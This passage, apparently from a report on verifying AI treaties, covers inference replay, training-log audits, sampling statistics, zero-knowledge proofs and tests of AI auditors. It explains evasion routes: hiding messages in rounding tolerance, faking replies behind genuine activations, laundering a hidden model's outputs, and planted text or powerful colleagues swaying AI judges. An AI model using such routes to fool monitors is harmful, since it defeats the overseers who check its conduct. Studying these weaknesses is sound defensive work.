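*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment and proposes tolerating small differences. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the host and the inspector use the same random numbers. More than 98 per cent of the tokens then match exactly. For each mismatch, the inspector measures how close its own copy of the model came to picking the host's token, and an honest host's mismatches are nearly all close calls. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on hosts that had secretly compressed a model's weights to four bits each. After 300 tokens, it could tell these hosts from honest ones more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The check also takes fairly little compute, because a model can read a finished reply several times faster than it can write one.

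Comparing numbers from inside the model is even faster, needing only two tokens to detect the same compression. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this shows only that the model could have processed the text. A host could write any reply, run the declared model over it, and submit the genuine internal numbers that result.

Tolerance also makes it possible to hide messages. If 2 per cent of tokens could plausibly be either of two words, a host might hide up to 20,000 bits in every million tokens by choosing between them, and to an inspector the choices would look like normal rounding differences.

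In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that this tolerance is unnecessary. In tests of models from several developers, outputs matched bit for bit whenever the chips, the software and its settings, and the batch size stayed the same, except in some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Only the batch size changes often, so the host would mainly need to record that one extra number at each step. Cankaya's emulator can imitate four types of Nvidia chip, though most of its tests covered only separate parts of a model.

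*Signed but Steerable* (2026) supports the main finding with a different kind of model, which turns text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size changed them by about one ten-millionth, or one ten-thousandth at lower precision. In one compressed format, the results also depended on which other texts were in the batch, and changed by up to 0.03. Cankaya never saw the contents of other requests affect the results. A host that used that compressed format would have to save whole batches, including other customers' requests.

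Developers could instead fix the order of the additions. According to Cankaya, an early version of this slowed models by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reports very little slowdown for its V4 models. If the slowdown is that small, a treaty could reasonably require a fixed order, because exact replay would then take much less record-keeping.

### Did this log produce these weights?

Training consists of many steps, in each of which the software uses the current weights and some data to calculate and make a small change to the weights. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using this to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally store fingerprints of the weights they held, and the developer would later have to show a training record that led to those weights.

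Suppose a training run has 500,000 steps and the host saves a copy of the weights after every 1,000. The host submits fingerprints of each copy, the data and the settings. The inspector picks one of the 500 intervals at random. Computers in the audit room load the weights from the start of that interval, repeat the 1,000 steps with the logged data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the host trained on different data, the two shouldn't match.

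Checking five intervals takes about 1 per cent as much computing as the original run. If the host falsified 50 of the 500 intervals, five checks have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it falsified only one, the chance is 1 per cent. Checking single steps would take much less computing, but the host would need to keep the weights from every step, which is about 400,000 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights.

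Later in 2023, Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud added a test that needs less computation. A model briefly retains some of the text it was just trained on, so a saved copy predicts text from the latest steps slightly better than text not yet used in training. If the log lists data that the run never used, this advantage should be missing. The inspector can check for it across the whole run without repeating any training. They also proposed a way for the developer to commit to the model's random starting point in advance. Otherwise, the developer could start with a model it had already trained in secret and log only the last, harmless part of the training.

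Rounding causes more trouble in training than in ordinary use, because each step starts from the previous step's rounded result and small differences can grow over 1,000 steps. An inspector who tolerates those differences gives the host room to make small changes of its own. Cankaya's experiments covered only running models, not training them. Training runs are also harder to tap because the chips exchange far more data. The inspector would have to put a whole training cluster behind one set of taps, or sample the very fast links inside it.

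Another open problem, listed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is how to detect code and data that a host has designed to fool partial re-runs. Even if the host hasn't cheated, a match shows only that the files produced the weights. The AI judge still has to read the files to decide whether, for example, ten thousand programming exercises amount to a course in AI research.

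### Is anything missing?

Inspectors can notice a missing file only if something else depends on it. The British inspectors could not rebuild Huawei's programs from only part of the source code, so trying to rebuild them could reveal a missing file. To detect missing records, an AI inspector likewise needs some measurement of the host's activity that the host didn't prepare.

The taps provide one, because the inspector holds a fingerprint of everything that crossed the cable. If the host deleted an incriminating exchange, it would be unable to match that exchange's fingerprint. The host could still invent an innocent label for the exchange, but the label would have to fit the data.

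Taps don't record activity among the chips, so the inspector also needs to account for the chips' time. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared work explains 6.5 million. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the missing 700,000 chip-hours are enough for 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's proposed limit for a training run. The host might reply that the chips were idle or broken. To check this, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the site's electricity use, since busy chips draw more power. But the host could also claim that its software is inefficient. Checking that claim requires knowing how fast a given job should run on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

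Exact replay could help with this, because rounding errors might reveal that a host handled 32 requests at once but reported 31. This is why Cankaya describes rounding errors as a fingerprint of the host's hardware and software. In the same experiments, however, batch size made no difference to the result when models were processing inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens. Even when models were generating output, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical numbers. A host that knew this could hide work where it doesn't change the rounding.

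### How many samples are enough

The audit room checks only random samples of a site's work. If a fraction p of the records are false, and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each honest record that turns up leaves the cheater undetected, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that this happens every time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives these results:

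| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

These figures hold only if the inspector chooses the samples and does so after the host has committed to the records. The Oversight Board complained in its 2021 report that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which Huawei products the centre examined.

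Random sampling works well for detecting violations that take a lot of computing, such as a forbidden training run, but it is nearly useless for finding a single incriminating document. If one record in ten million describes a secret project, 3,000 random checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. To find that document, a judge would have to search the records rather than sample them.

The formula also applies to false alarms. If each check wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, an inspector who makes 3,000 checks has a 95 per cent chance of accusing an honest host at least once. Exact replay can keep such errors rare, but an AI judge assessing what the data is for probably can't.

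### Why a hidden cheater is easier to deter

The sampling figures, which look weak against an enemy who can keep trying, are stronger against a state that breaks a treaty in secret. Such a state usually wants to stay in the treaty so that the other side continues to hold back, which means it has to escape detection every time. If each monthly inspection has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it, the chance of being caught within a year is 72 per cent.

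*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a cheater a covert adversary. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the expected gain. An inspector can therefore combine several checks, none of which has to be unbeatable. Stored records also help, because the audit room can examine them again with better software, and a host that cheats now has to guess what a judge will be able to detect in three years.

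The argument is sound, but it depends on the size of the gain. If a state expects a secret AI programme to be worth twice what it would lose by being caught, even certain detection won't deter it. The argument also depends on whether anybody acts on what the inspectors find. In 2010, British officials first demanded that Huawei keep proper track of its software versions, and inspectors were still finding the same faults in 2018. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* reports that the government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from the 5G network by 2027. The decision followed new American sanctions, which the NCSC feared would stop it vouching for some products.

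Huawei said source code was missing because staff had sent only the parts that British customers had paid for, and there is no evidence of anything worse. But a state hiding a project could leave files out in the same way and, if caught, apologise for the mistake and send the rest. A treaty would probably have to treat repeated gaps as violations whatever the reason. This would be hard on disorganised laboratories, but it would give them a strong incentive to keep better records.

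### What monitored machines reveal about the others

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared work from finding undeclared work, which could be on known machines or in hidden data centres. If every method described here succeeded, an inspector could conclude that the monitored chips had done the declared work and had little time for anything else. Like any check of declared sites, this would not rule out a project on unmonitored chips.

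Monitoring would still make a secret project harder. If a host trained a model at a hidden site and moved it to a monitored one for use, the weights would pass through a tap as a very large file with no matching training log. To avoid this, the host would have to run the model at a hidden site too, which takes more chips, more power and more people who might talk.

Bringing back text the hidden model had written would be easier. The host could add it to the training data of a declared model, which might then learn some of the hidden model's abilities. The fingerprints would match, the log would be genuine, and a re-run would produce exactly the right weights. A judge would have a chance of noticing only if it checked where the text had come from.

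## Zero-knowledge proofs compared with an AI's judgment

The sealed room is necessary because a computer that the host doesn't control has to read the host's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting the host run the check on its own computers and send the inspector a proof that the answer is right, which would reveal nothing else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such proofs as a "plan B" that could replace the room once they are mature enough.

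A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a computer. *Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma* (Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a host who has two cups of marbles and wants to show that they hold the same number without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, the host privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket.

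An honest host always passes, a property called completeness. Soundness means that a cheating host will probably fail. If the cups hold 30 and 20, the host can put 70 and 80 in the buckets, but half the time the inspector will pair them the other way and count 110 and 90. Over five rounds, the inspector has a 97 per cent chance of catching a host that cheats every time. The test is also zero-knowledge, because an inspector facing an honest host always counts 100, whatever the cups held.

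### Warheads that leave a blank image

The marbles illustrate a method of warhead inspection that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in 2014. According to Taranto (2016) in *Nuclear Science*, the project began when a computer scientist told Glaser about zero-knowledge proofs at a faculty lunch.

A generator fires fast neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors. Different materials let different numbers through, so the counts would normally form a rough, highly secret image of its interior. The detectors can be vials of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a lasting, visible bubble, so the vial stores the count without electronics. The host can also add bubbles beforehand, and nobody can tell them from bubbles made during the test.

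If the two sides agree that every detector should end with about 1,000 bubbles, the host preloads 700 in a detector where a genuine warhead would add 300, and 550 in one where it would add 450. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the image is blank.

The host brings two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which to use with the reference warhead and which with the warhead being tested. Suppose the second warhead is a fake that adds 500 bubbles at the first position instead of 300. The host could hide the difference by preloading that warhead's detector with 500 bubbles, so that both totals come to 1,000. But if the inspector swaps the sets, the genuine warhead's detector ends at 800 and the fake's at 1,200. The host has at most a 50% chance of avoiding detection each time.

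Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about 32 when the average is 1,000, so a count of 800 would stand out. But if the host preloaded exactly 700 every time, only the measured 300 would vary, by about 17, and an inspector who saw enough results could work out the secret 300 from their spread. The host therefore varies the preload randomly too, so that the total varies by about 32 whatever the warhead contains.

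Detecting smaller changes requires more neutrons. In simulations by Philippe and colleagues, a count of 1,000 neutrons could be enough to reveal that someone had replaced a large amount of tungsten with lead. A 95 per cent chance of detecting the replacement of 7 per cent of about eight kilograms of tungsten could require a count of 32,000.

If the warheads match, the inspector can take the detectors away to study, which the host could never allow with the electronic machines described earlier. Before the test, however, the detectors must be kept as secret as the warhead, because anyone who knows that a preload is 700 can work out the 300. A host that mixed up the detectors could expose part of the secret image to the inspector. In 2016 the Princeton team reported a laboratory trial in which bubble detectors confirmed that two test objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

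In R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017), Peter Marleau of Sandia objects that the inspector has difficulty trusting the result, because the preloaded detectors are secret and the host therefore has to prepare them and carry out the measurement itself.

Marleau's alternative, CONFIDANTE, needs no preloading. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector, which sits inside a rotating cylinder. The cylinder has a pattern of openings, and one half is the inverse of the other, so when more radiation gets through from one object, less gets through from the other. If the objects are identical, the detector might receive 40 counts from one and 60 from the other, then 70 and 30 a moment later, but the total stays at 100. The detector never records either object's pattern, so the inspector can run the equipment and watch the data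 live.

Sandia tested CONFIDANTE at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with pieces of plutonium dioxide. Two identical hemispheres gave a constant rate, and two different objects did not. If the objects are slightly misaligned, the data could reveal their outlines. Marleau proposes reducing the data to a single number, but the inspector would then have to trust the device that does so.

Both warhead verification systems can show only that two objects match, so they still need a genuine warhead for comparison. An AI treaty has no such reference, because no approved training run exists that every lawful one should resemble. The host would have to give mathematical proofs of facts about its own records.

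### Proofs about neural networks

A typical proof shows that the model with a certain fingerprint, given a certain text, produces a certain reply. The host runs the model and commits to the intermediate numbers. The proof system then turns the claim that every step was correct into an equation between two polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x. If any step is wrong, the polynomials differ.

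Two different polynomials whose highest power is d are equal at no more than d values of x, so comparing them at one random value almost always exposes an error. A hash of the host's commitments determines that value, so the host can't choose a convenient one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with about 2¹²⁴ values to choose from at this stage and about a one in 10³¹ chance that a false proof passes.

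These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. The table gives two results from 2024 and two from late 2026.

| System | Weights in the model | Text covered | Hardware | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million | One run | 128 processor cores | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | One graphics chip | 803 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
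| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | One Nvidia H100 | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic and academic partners, can prove which AI model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from this model, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the checker never sees the weights.

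By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's single most likely next token after the given text, according to Solberg. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditing models that are already public.

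Sampling takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the host commits to the whole computation and then reveals the numbers along sampled paths through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM on a model with seven billion weights. However, the inspector sees some of the model's internal numbers and may miss errors elsewhere in the network.

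### Why the statement has to be exact

The rounding differences that complicate exact reruns also complicate proofs, because a proof needs one correct result for every step. Sable and FlashProve solve this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. The replacement behaves slightly differently. In Sable's main test, it chose the same next token as the original model at 86.3 per cent of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

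Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies don't serve these replacements to their customers. If the original and the replacement disagree, an honest company can't prove that its reply was genuine. The missing proof also reveals information about the secret model, because whether the two disagree depends on numbers inside it.

Song's system instead checks random parts of the original model's computation and tolerates normal rounding. It took about 450 seconds to make a proof for a model with 600 million weights. At the default settings, though, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes about 6.6 times as much work.

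Such an allowance would be useless for an AI judge, whose verdict may be one token at the end of thousands of tokens of notes. Song's objection to whole-number models also matters less here, because two states can adopt the whole-number version as their official judge and test that version, whether or not anyone uses the original.

Even simple sums can go wrong in a zero-knowledge proof. Sable's basic arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2,130,706,433, as a clock does at 12. If a proof recorded training totals in units of 10¹⁵ operations without guarding against this, a run of 2,130,706,438 units, more than twice MIRI's proposed limit, would appear as a run of only five units. Solberg prevents this by also proving that the numbers in each step are too small to wrap.

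### Proving how a model was trained

Training is much harder to prove than a single reply because it has many steps, each depending on the one before. The best results so far cover small adjustments to a model or short pieces of training.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In the smaller of two configurations, proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days, but checking the combined proof took only 0.13 seconds.

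*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion weights, using synthetic numbers. For the largest model, proving the operations that the method covers took about 131 seconds per 512 tokens on an Nvidia A100 chip. Committing to the weights took roughly another half hour. At that proving rate, a training run of two trillion tokens would take one such chip about 16,000 years to prove.

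Random sampling makes zero-knowledge proofs manageable. Proving 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of 512 tokens each would take about four and a half days on one chip. If one piece in a thousand were false, a sample of that size would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The host could produce the proofs without letting anyone else's computer read the data. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are also working on proofs of how much computation a training run used (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026), which is the figure needed to check compliance with a limit on training.

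### One arithmetic rule and one semantic rule

Suppose the host's log lists 10,000 training runs, and the inspector already has the log's fingerprint. The host can prove that the log matches the fingerprint and that, for every run, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens is below 10²⁴. The inspector learns that both claims are true, but nothing else about any particular run.

Proving the hash of a log should be quick. Solberg measured part of the proving time for a hash at 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block. At that rate, a ten-gigabyte log would take about seven minutes, and the full proof would take somewhat longer.

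An AI judge could answer the same question, but it might overlook a run, and both sides would need to trust the room where it worked. The proof is clearly better if the log is well organized. If the log is messy, a judge may still have to find the totals before the proof can be made. Neither method can detect a run that the host left out of the log.

A proof system needs a formula or program that gives an answer for every possible set of records. Nobody knows how to write one that determines whether any project aimed to make general-purpose AI more capable. Shumailov and colleagues would therefore use a language model for imprecise tasks and cryptography for exact ones. They also suggest combining the two by having the model write the formula for any part that cryptography can handle.

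Zero-knowledge proofs could work for bounded rules. For example, an AI could write a program that searches training code for methods missing from the approved list, engineers from both states could review the program, and the host could prove the program's result.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system that offers something similar for training data. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a formula applied to the data and weights, such as the number of training documents that came from a list of AI research websites. The count would be exact, but a host could evade the check by rewriting the documents, and a high count wouldn't prove that anyone meant to break the rule.

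The parties could also prove that an agreed AI judge gave a particular answer to the semantic question. The table compares this with the other two methods.

| | Proof of the training totals | AI judge of research aims in a sealed room | Proof of the AI judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties must trust | The mathematics and the proof software | The judge, the room and the computers in it | The judge, the mathematics and the proof software |
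| Chance of a wrong answer from true records | About one in 10³¹ if the software is sound | The judge's error rate | The judge's error rate |
| What the inspector learns | Whether every run is within the limit | The verdict and anything that leaks from the room | The verdict |
| Cost | Probably minutes of computing | Running the judge, plus building and guarding the room | About 40 to 95 times the computing needed to run the judge |
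| Who can recheck it | Anyone who has the proof | Anyone the host lets repeat the audit | Anyone can recheck the proof, but rechecking the judgment requires the files |

### Proving what the judge answered

In this last method, the two states would agree on the judge's weights and instructions. The host would hand over fingerprints of its files, and the inspector would then supply a random number that determines any random choices the judge makes. The host would run the judge on its own computers and send the verdict with a proof. The inspector could check the proof at home, on a machine it trusts.

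None of the inspector's equipment would come near the host's secrets, so there would be nothing to wipe or guard afterwards. Even a host that had rigged its computers couldn't produce a valid proof of an answer the judge didn't give. This would be a big improvement on commercial enclaves, which the owner of the building can break into.

The inspector must choose the random number. If the host could choose it, a host that was breaking the rules, and that the judge would clear one time in five, could run the judge 20 times in private with a different number each time. It would then have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one "compliant" verdict with a valid proof. Even when the inspector chooses the number, the host could still test different versions of its files on the judge before handing over the fingerprints.

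Existing systems would need changes because they mostly hide the wrong information. FlashProve hides a model's weights from a customer who knows the input text. In an inspection, both sides could have the judge's weights, but the input would contain the host's secret files, which would have to stay hidden along with the judge's notes. Song's design hides some instructions and the model's reasoning, but an inspection proof would also have to link every file the judge read to a fingerprint the inspector already held.

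The software may also have faults. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is sound and hides what it should. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. They supply a slow proof checker written in Lean as well as a fast one, and the two agreed on every test proof. An inspector with only a few verdicts to check could use the slow one. The host faces a greater risk, because nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs, and a mistake in it could leak secrets.

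If a judge the size of Sable's test model read ten million tokens of code and documents, proving its work would take one chip about three days and cost only about $170 at the rental price Solberg uses. But Sable would have to divide the files into pieces of about 16,000 tokens, so the judge couldn't follow a reference from one piece to another. Sable's proofs would also reveal information about the files, because they are not zero-knowledge.

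FlashProve provides zero knowledge, but its pieces are only 1,024 tokens long. Its proofs take 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally, compared with 41 to 50 times for Sable. Proving a 56-minute audit, Rowstron's average, would take about 38 to 88 hours on equivalent hardware if the audit consisted entirely of computation. A state could easily afford that for an important inspection. The harder engineering problem is to prove a long investigation in which a capable judge moves between thousands of secret files.

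Even a perfect proof would show only that the agreed judge returned "compliant" for the committed files. A judge that misses 5 per cent of violations would still miss 5 per cent if every verdict came with a proof. If a comment planted in the files misled the judge, the proof would still be valid, because the judge did return that verdict on those files.

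## How reliably AI systems audit large codebases and training logs

A proof can show that the agreed AI judge gave a verdict, but only tests on material with known answers can show how often its verdicts are right. These tests need to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of real violations the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant cases it flags by mistake. Published tests measure detection much better than false alarms, and most use papers, business records or small experiments instead of a laboratory's secret files.

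### Flaws in software

AI systems have become very good at finding some kinds of flaw. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a search for errors in ptxas, an Nvidia program that translates code into instructions for the company's chips. The author had the AI tools Codex and Claude build a fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test programs and looks for wrong results. Based on earlier attempts, the author expected a handful of bugs after a few weeks. In three days, the fuzzer found 40 programs that ptxas translated wrongly. A week later it had found about 80, though some probably had the same cause. The author never read the fuzzer's code, and attributes the improvement to the difference between ChatGPT 5.2 and 5.5.

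Anyone can confirm each of these findings by running the program through ptxas and seeing the wrong result, but no similar test can confirm that no errors remain. If the author had stopped after three days, the first 40 results would not have shown that another week of work would find 40 more. An AI judge that reports a violation can point to a file, but the reliability of a "compliant" verdict depends entirely on how rarely the judge misses violations.

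The parties could run a search twice to estimate how many flaws it missed. Suppose two independent searches each find 40 flaws, and 20 of those flaws are the same. Each search found half of the other's flaws, which suggests that each finds about half of all flaws and that there are about 80 in total. The two searches found 60 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered. But two runs of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so their results overlap more than those of independent searches, and the estimate comes out too low.

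### Code that differs from its description

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) measured how much AI models miss when they compare scientific papers with their code. Its 92 real mismatches came from problems that programmers had reported in published code and from studies that tried to reproduce earlier results. In one mismatch, the code forced two numbers into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper didn't mention. The collection leaves out ordinary bugs and settings that a user can change.

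Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and had to list the mismatches between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 mismatches (46.7 per cent). Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe the best models as precise, meaning that the mismatches they reported were usually real. The models' main weakness was failing to find mismatches.

Small mismatches like these are a much better guide to treaty inspections than the unrelated papers in *Agentic Witnessing*. The models were especially bad at noticing when code did something the paper left out, which is what an inspector would be looking for. They also did worse with papers outside their training data, and a laboratory's secret files would be outside it too.

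Long material was another difficulty. The median paper and its code totaled about 57,000 tokens, while a laboratory with ten million tokens of code and documents would have about 175 times as much.

The figure of 46.7 per cent is probably too low for a judge built today. Newer models are stronger, and the models in this test wrote their lists from a single prompt, while a judge could spend hours searching files and following references. A violation may also leave several traces. If a forbidden method appears in four places and the judge has a 46.7 per cent chance of noticing each one, it has a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one, assuming its misses are independent.

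Still, a clean result from a judge like this is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that the host is hiding something. If a judge with a detection rate of 46.7 per cent finds nothing, that chance falls only to 5.6 per cent, even if the judge never raises false alarms. With a detection rate of 95 per cent, it would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

When building their collection, Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 a description of each candidate mismatch and asked whether it existed, then settled any disagreements themselves. Checking a described mismatch is easier than finding one unaided, so a judge should do better with a specific lead. If a whistleblower says that a laboratory has hidden a forbidden method in its data-loading code, the parties could improve the audit by asking the judge to check that claim directly.

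### Recognising training from power and temperature

A judge can answer some questions without reading any secret files. For example, a chip's power use can help show whether it is training a model or responding to users. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, which tends to make power use rise and fall in a regular pattern, whereas requests from users are less regular.

Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an AI inspector built by Hausenloy and Li from Anthropic's Claude and some supporting software. The inspector reads a record of a machine's power use, activity, memory, clock speed and temperature, then returns a verdict, its level of confidence and the signals it relied on. In a demonstration, it judged whether a machine was training a model or running one, and how big the model was. The paper gives no error rates,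 so the demonstration shows that an AI agent can attempt the task, but not how reliable its answers are.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tests a statistical method on a single chip. The researchers recorded power use while the chip trained and ran Llama and Qwen language models, and while it trained an older text model and an image classifier. The method learns what language-model training looks like and classes everything else as some other job, so it doesn't need examples of every job a chip might do.

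Large training runs use thousands of chips, and a pattern that is clear on one chip may be harder to interpret across a whole data centre. *TRACE artifact* contains the code and results of a study on what an auditor could learn from a data centre's measurements. The study separates the task of detecting a large training run from those of ruling one out and identifying who was responsible. This makes sense because a suspicious pattern might be enough to detect a run, but an ordinary one would not be enough to rule it out. The study includes two real cases, but outsiders can't check them because their raw data is not public.

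Power measurements also can't show what a training run was for. They would probably work poorly for reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of running a model. They may be most useful for choosing which machines' records an AI judge should read.

### Audits of 100 records from AI agents

The clearest recent figures on how well AI systems read logs come from simulated offices. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work together in several business settings and recorded their messages, actions and results. An AI auditor then checked each record against the company's policies. In one record, four customer service agents each paid the same customer an amount they were allowed to pay, but the total was $54.99, above the company's $40 limit.

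The researchers chose 100 records, 44 of which contained a failure that they already knew about. They did not tell the auditor what kind of failure to look for. Four models did the same audits:

| Auditor | Known failures found | Other records flagged | Same answer as GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 | 93 of 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 | 86 of 100 |
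| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 49 of 100 |

The top two results are impressive, although finding 44 out of 44 is statistically consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7 per cent. A treaty judge would face a harder task, because a party to a treaty might try to hide violations, whereas nobody in these offices was trying to hide anything from an auditor.

Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer on only 49 records, compared with about 38 expected if their answers had been unrelated. Most of the disagreement came from Grok flagging far fewer records. Judging from the totals, Sol flagged 50 records that Grok passed, while Grok flagged only one that Sol passed. Two states that each tested only their preferred model could reach very different conclusions about how well AI audits work.

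The auditor could report any broken rule, so the 33 other records that Sol flagged may have contained other problems and should not simply be counted as false alarms. Ma and colleagues checked this with a second set of 100 runs, after changing the offices' procedures to prevent the known failures. The auditor flagged 30 of these runs for other reasons. The researchers classed 14 of the findings as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven leads. Most of the extra findings were therefore probably real, though the people who classified them had also developed the auditor.

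This is useful to a company that wants to improve its procedures, but it would cause trouble in a treaty, because a judge allowed to report any fault will find one in most organisations. The parties would need to limit the judge to checking the agreed rule, and test it on laboratories that comply with that rule but are untidy in other ways.

The instructions greatly affected the quality of the evidence. Under the full procedure, the auditor had to cite the exact steps in the record that supported each finding, and 80 of Sol's 81 findings had citations that led to real steps. When the researchers asked for a simple written audit instead, Sol still found 43 of the 44 known failures, but only 42 of its 87 findings had traceable citations. In a sealed environment, ordinary software could check the citations without releasing them and reject any finding whose citations don't match real steps.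 This would catch invented evidence but not a misreading of real evidence.

The simulations also show how records can become wrong when nobody is cheating. In 38 of 150 runs of a sales office, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved a discount or submitted it for approval. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were personally inclined to support an 18 per cent discount. A later summary left out that the pricing committee hadn't approved it, and the email then presented the discount as approved. If AI agents keep a laboratory's records in the same way, an honest host could hand over a log of a review that never took place. A judge should therefore rely on the original records rather than summaries wherever possible.

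### Evidence that someone has altered

AI judges have done much worse at noticing altered evidence. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) asked two small, fast models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, to decide whether files of evidence showed that a change to a computer network had worked. Six of the files were sound, and the other 24 each had one visible defect, such as a later measurement that contradicted an earlier one, or a summary from monitoring software presented as raw output from a device.

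Both models read every file three times and accepted all 30, including the 24 defective ones. A fixed set of rules accepted only the six sound files.

The test was easy for the rules because the researchers had written them for its four kinds of defect. Stronger models might also have done better. But a judge that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, so a low false-alarm rate means little by itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that software, not an AI's judgment, should enforce known, exactly defined checks. This supports the earlier idea of having ordinary software, rather than the judge, add up training totals.

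Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, because rewording can defeat them. In another of the simulated offices, Ma and colleagues looked for confidential information that had reached people not allowed to see it. An AI judge found leaks in 70 of 90 runs. Software that searched for exact copies of the confidential entries found only 32 of those 70, because the agents had often paraphrased. Adding a list of typical phrases raised the number to 64, but somebody had to think of those phrases first, and a host hiding a forbidden project would choose ones that weren't on the list.

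The accuracy of an audit depends on what the log covers as much as on who reads it. Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 attempts to set up a network. A method that used only the record of commands and their immediate results rejected all 45, including the 32 that had worked. Another method also took measurements from the network afterwards and judged every attempt correctly. A training log that lists only the host's instructions would have a similar gap, since the instructions don't show what the finished model can do.

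### How far a false claim sways an AI reviewer

The prompt injection success rates mentioned earlier range from 2 to 92 per cent, depending on the model, the attack and the number of attempts. Planted text can also make a false claim that seems to come from someone important, without containing an instruction.

Ma and colleagues had ten models investigate the cause of a technical incident. The real cause was inside the company, but a co-worker claimed that an outside supplier was to blame. The official report blamed the supplier in 1.7 per cent of runs when the co-worker was an intern, and in 20 per cent when the co-worker was a vice-president with power over the model. The models also opened fewer pieces of evidence when the claim came from the vice-president.

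The models differed widely. With the powerful vice-president, four of the ten never blamed the supplier, while Grok 4.20 did so in two-thirds of its runs. A follow-up suggests that power matters more than rank, though its 48 runs were too few to be conclusive. Errors were 25 percentage points more common when the colleague had power over the reviewer, but a senior title didn't increase them.

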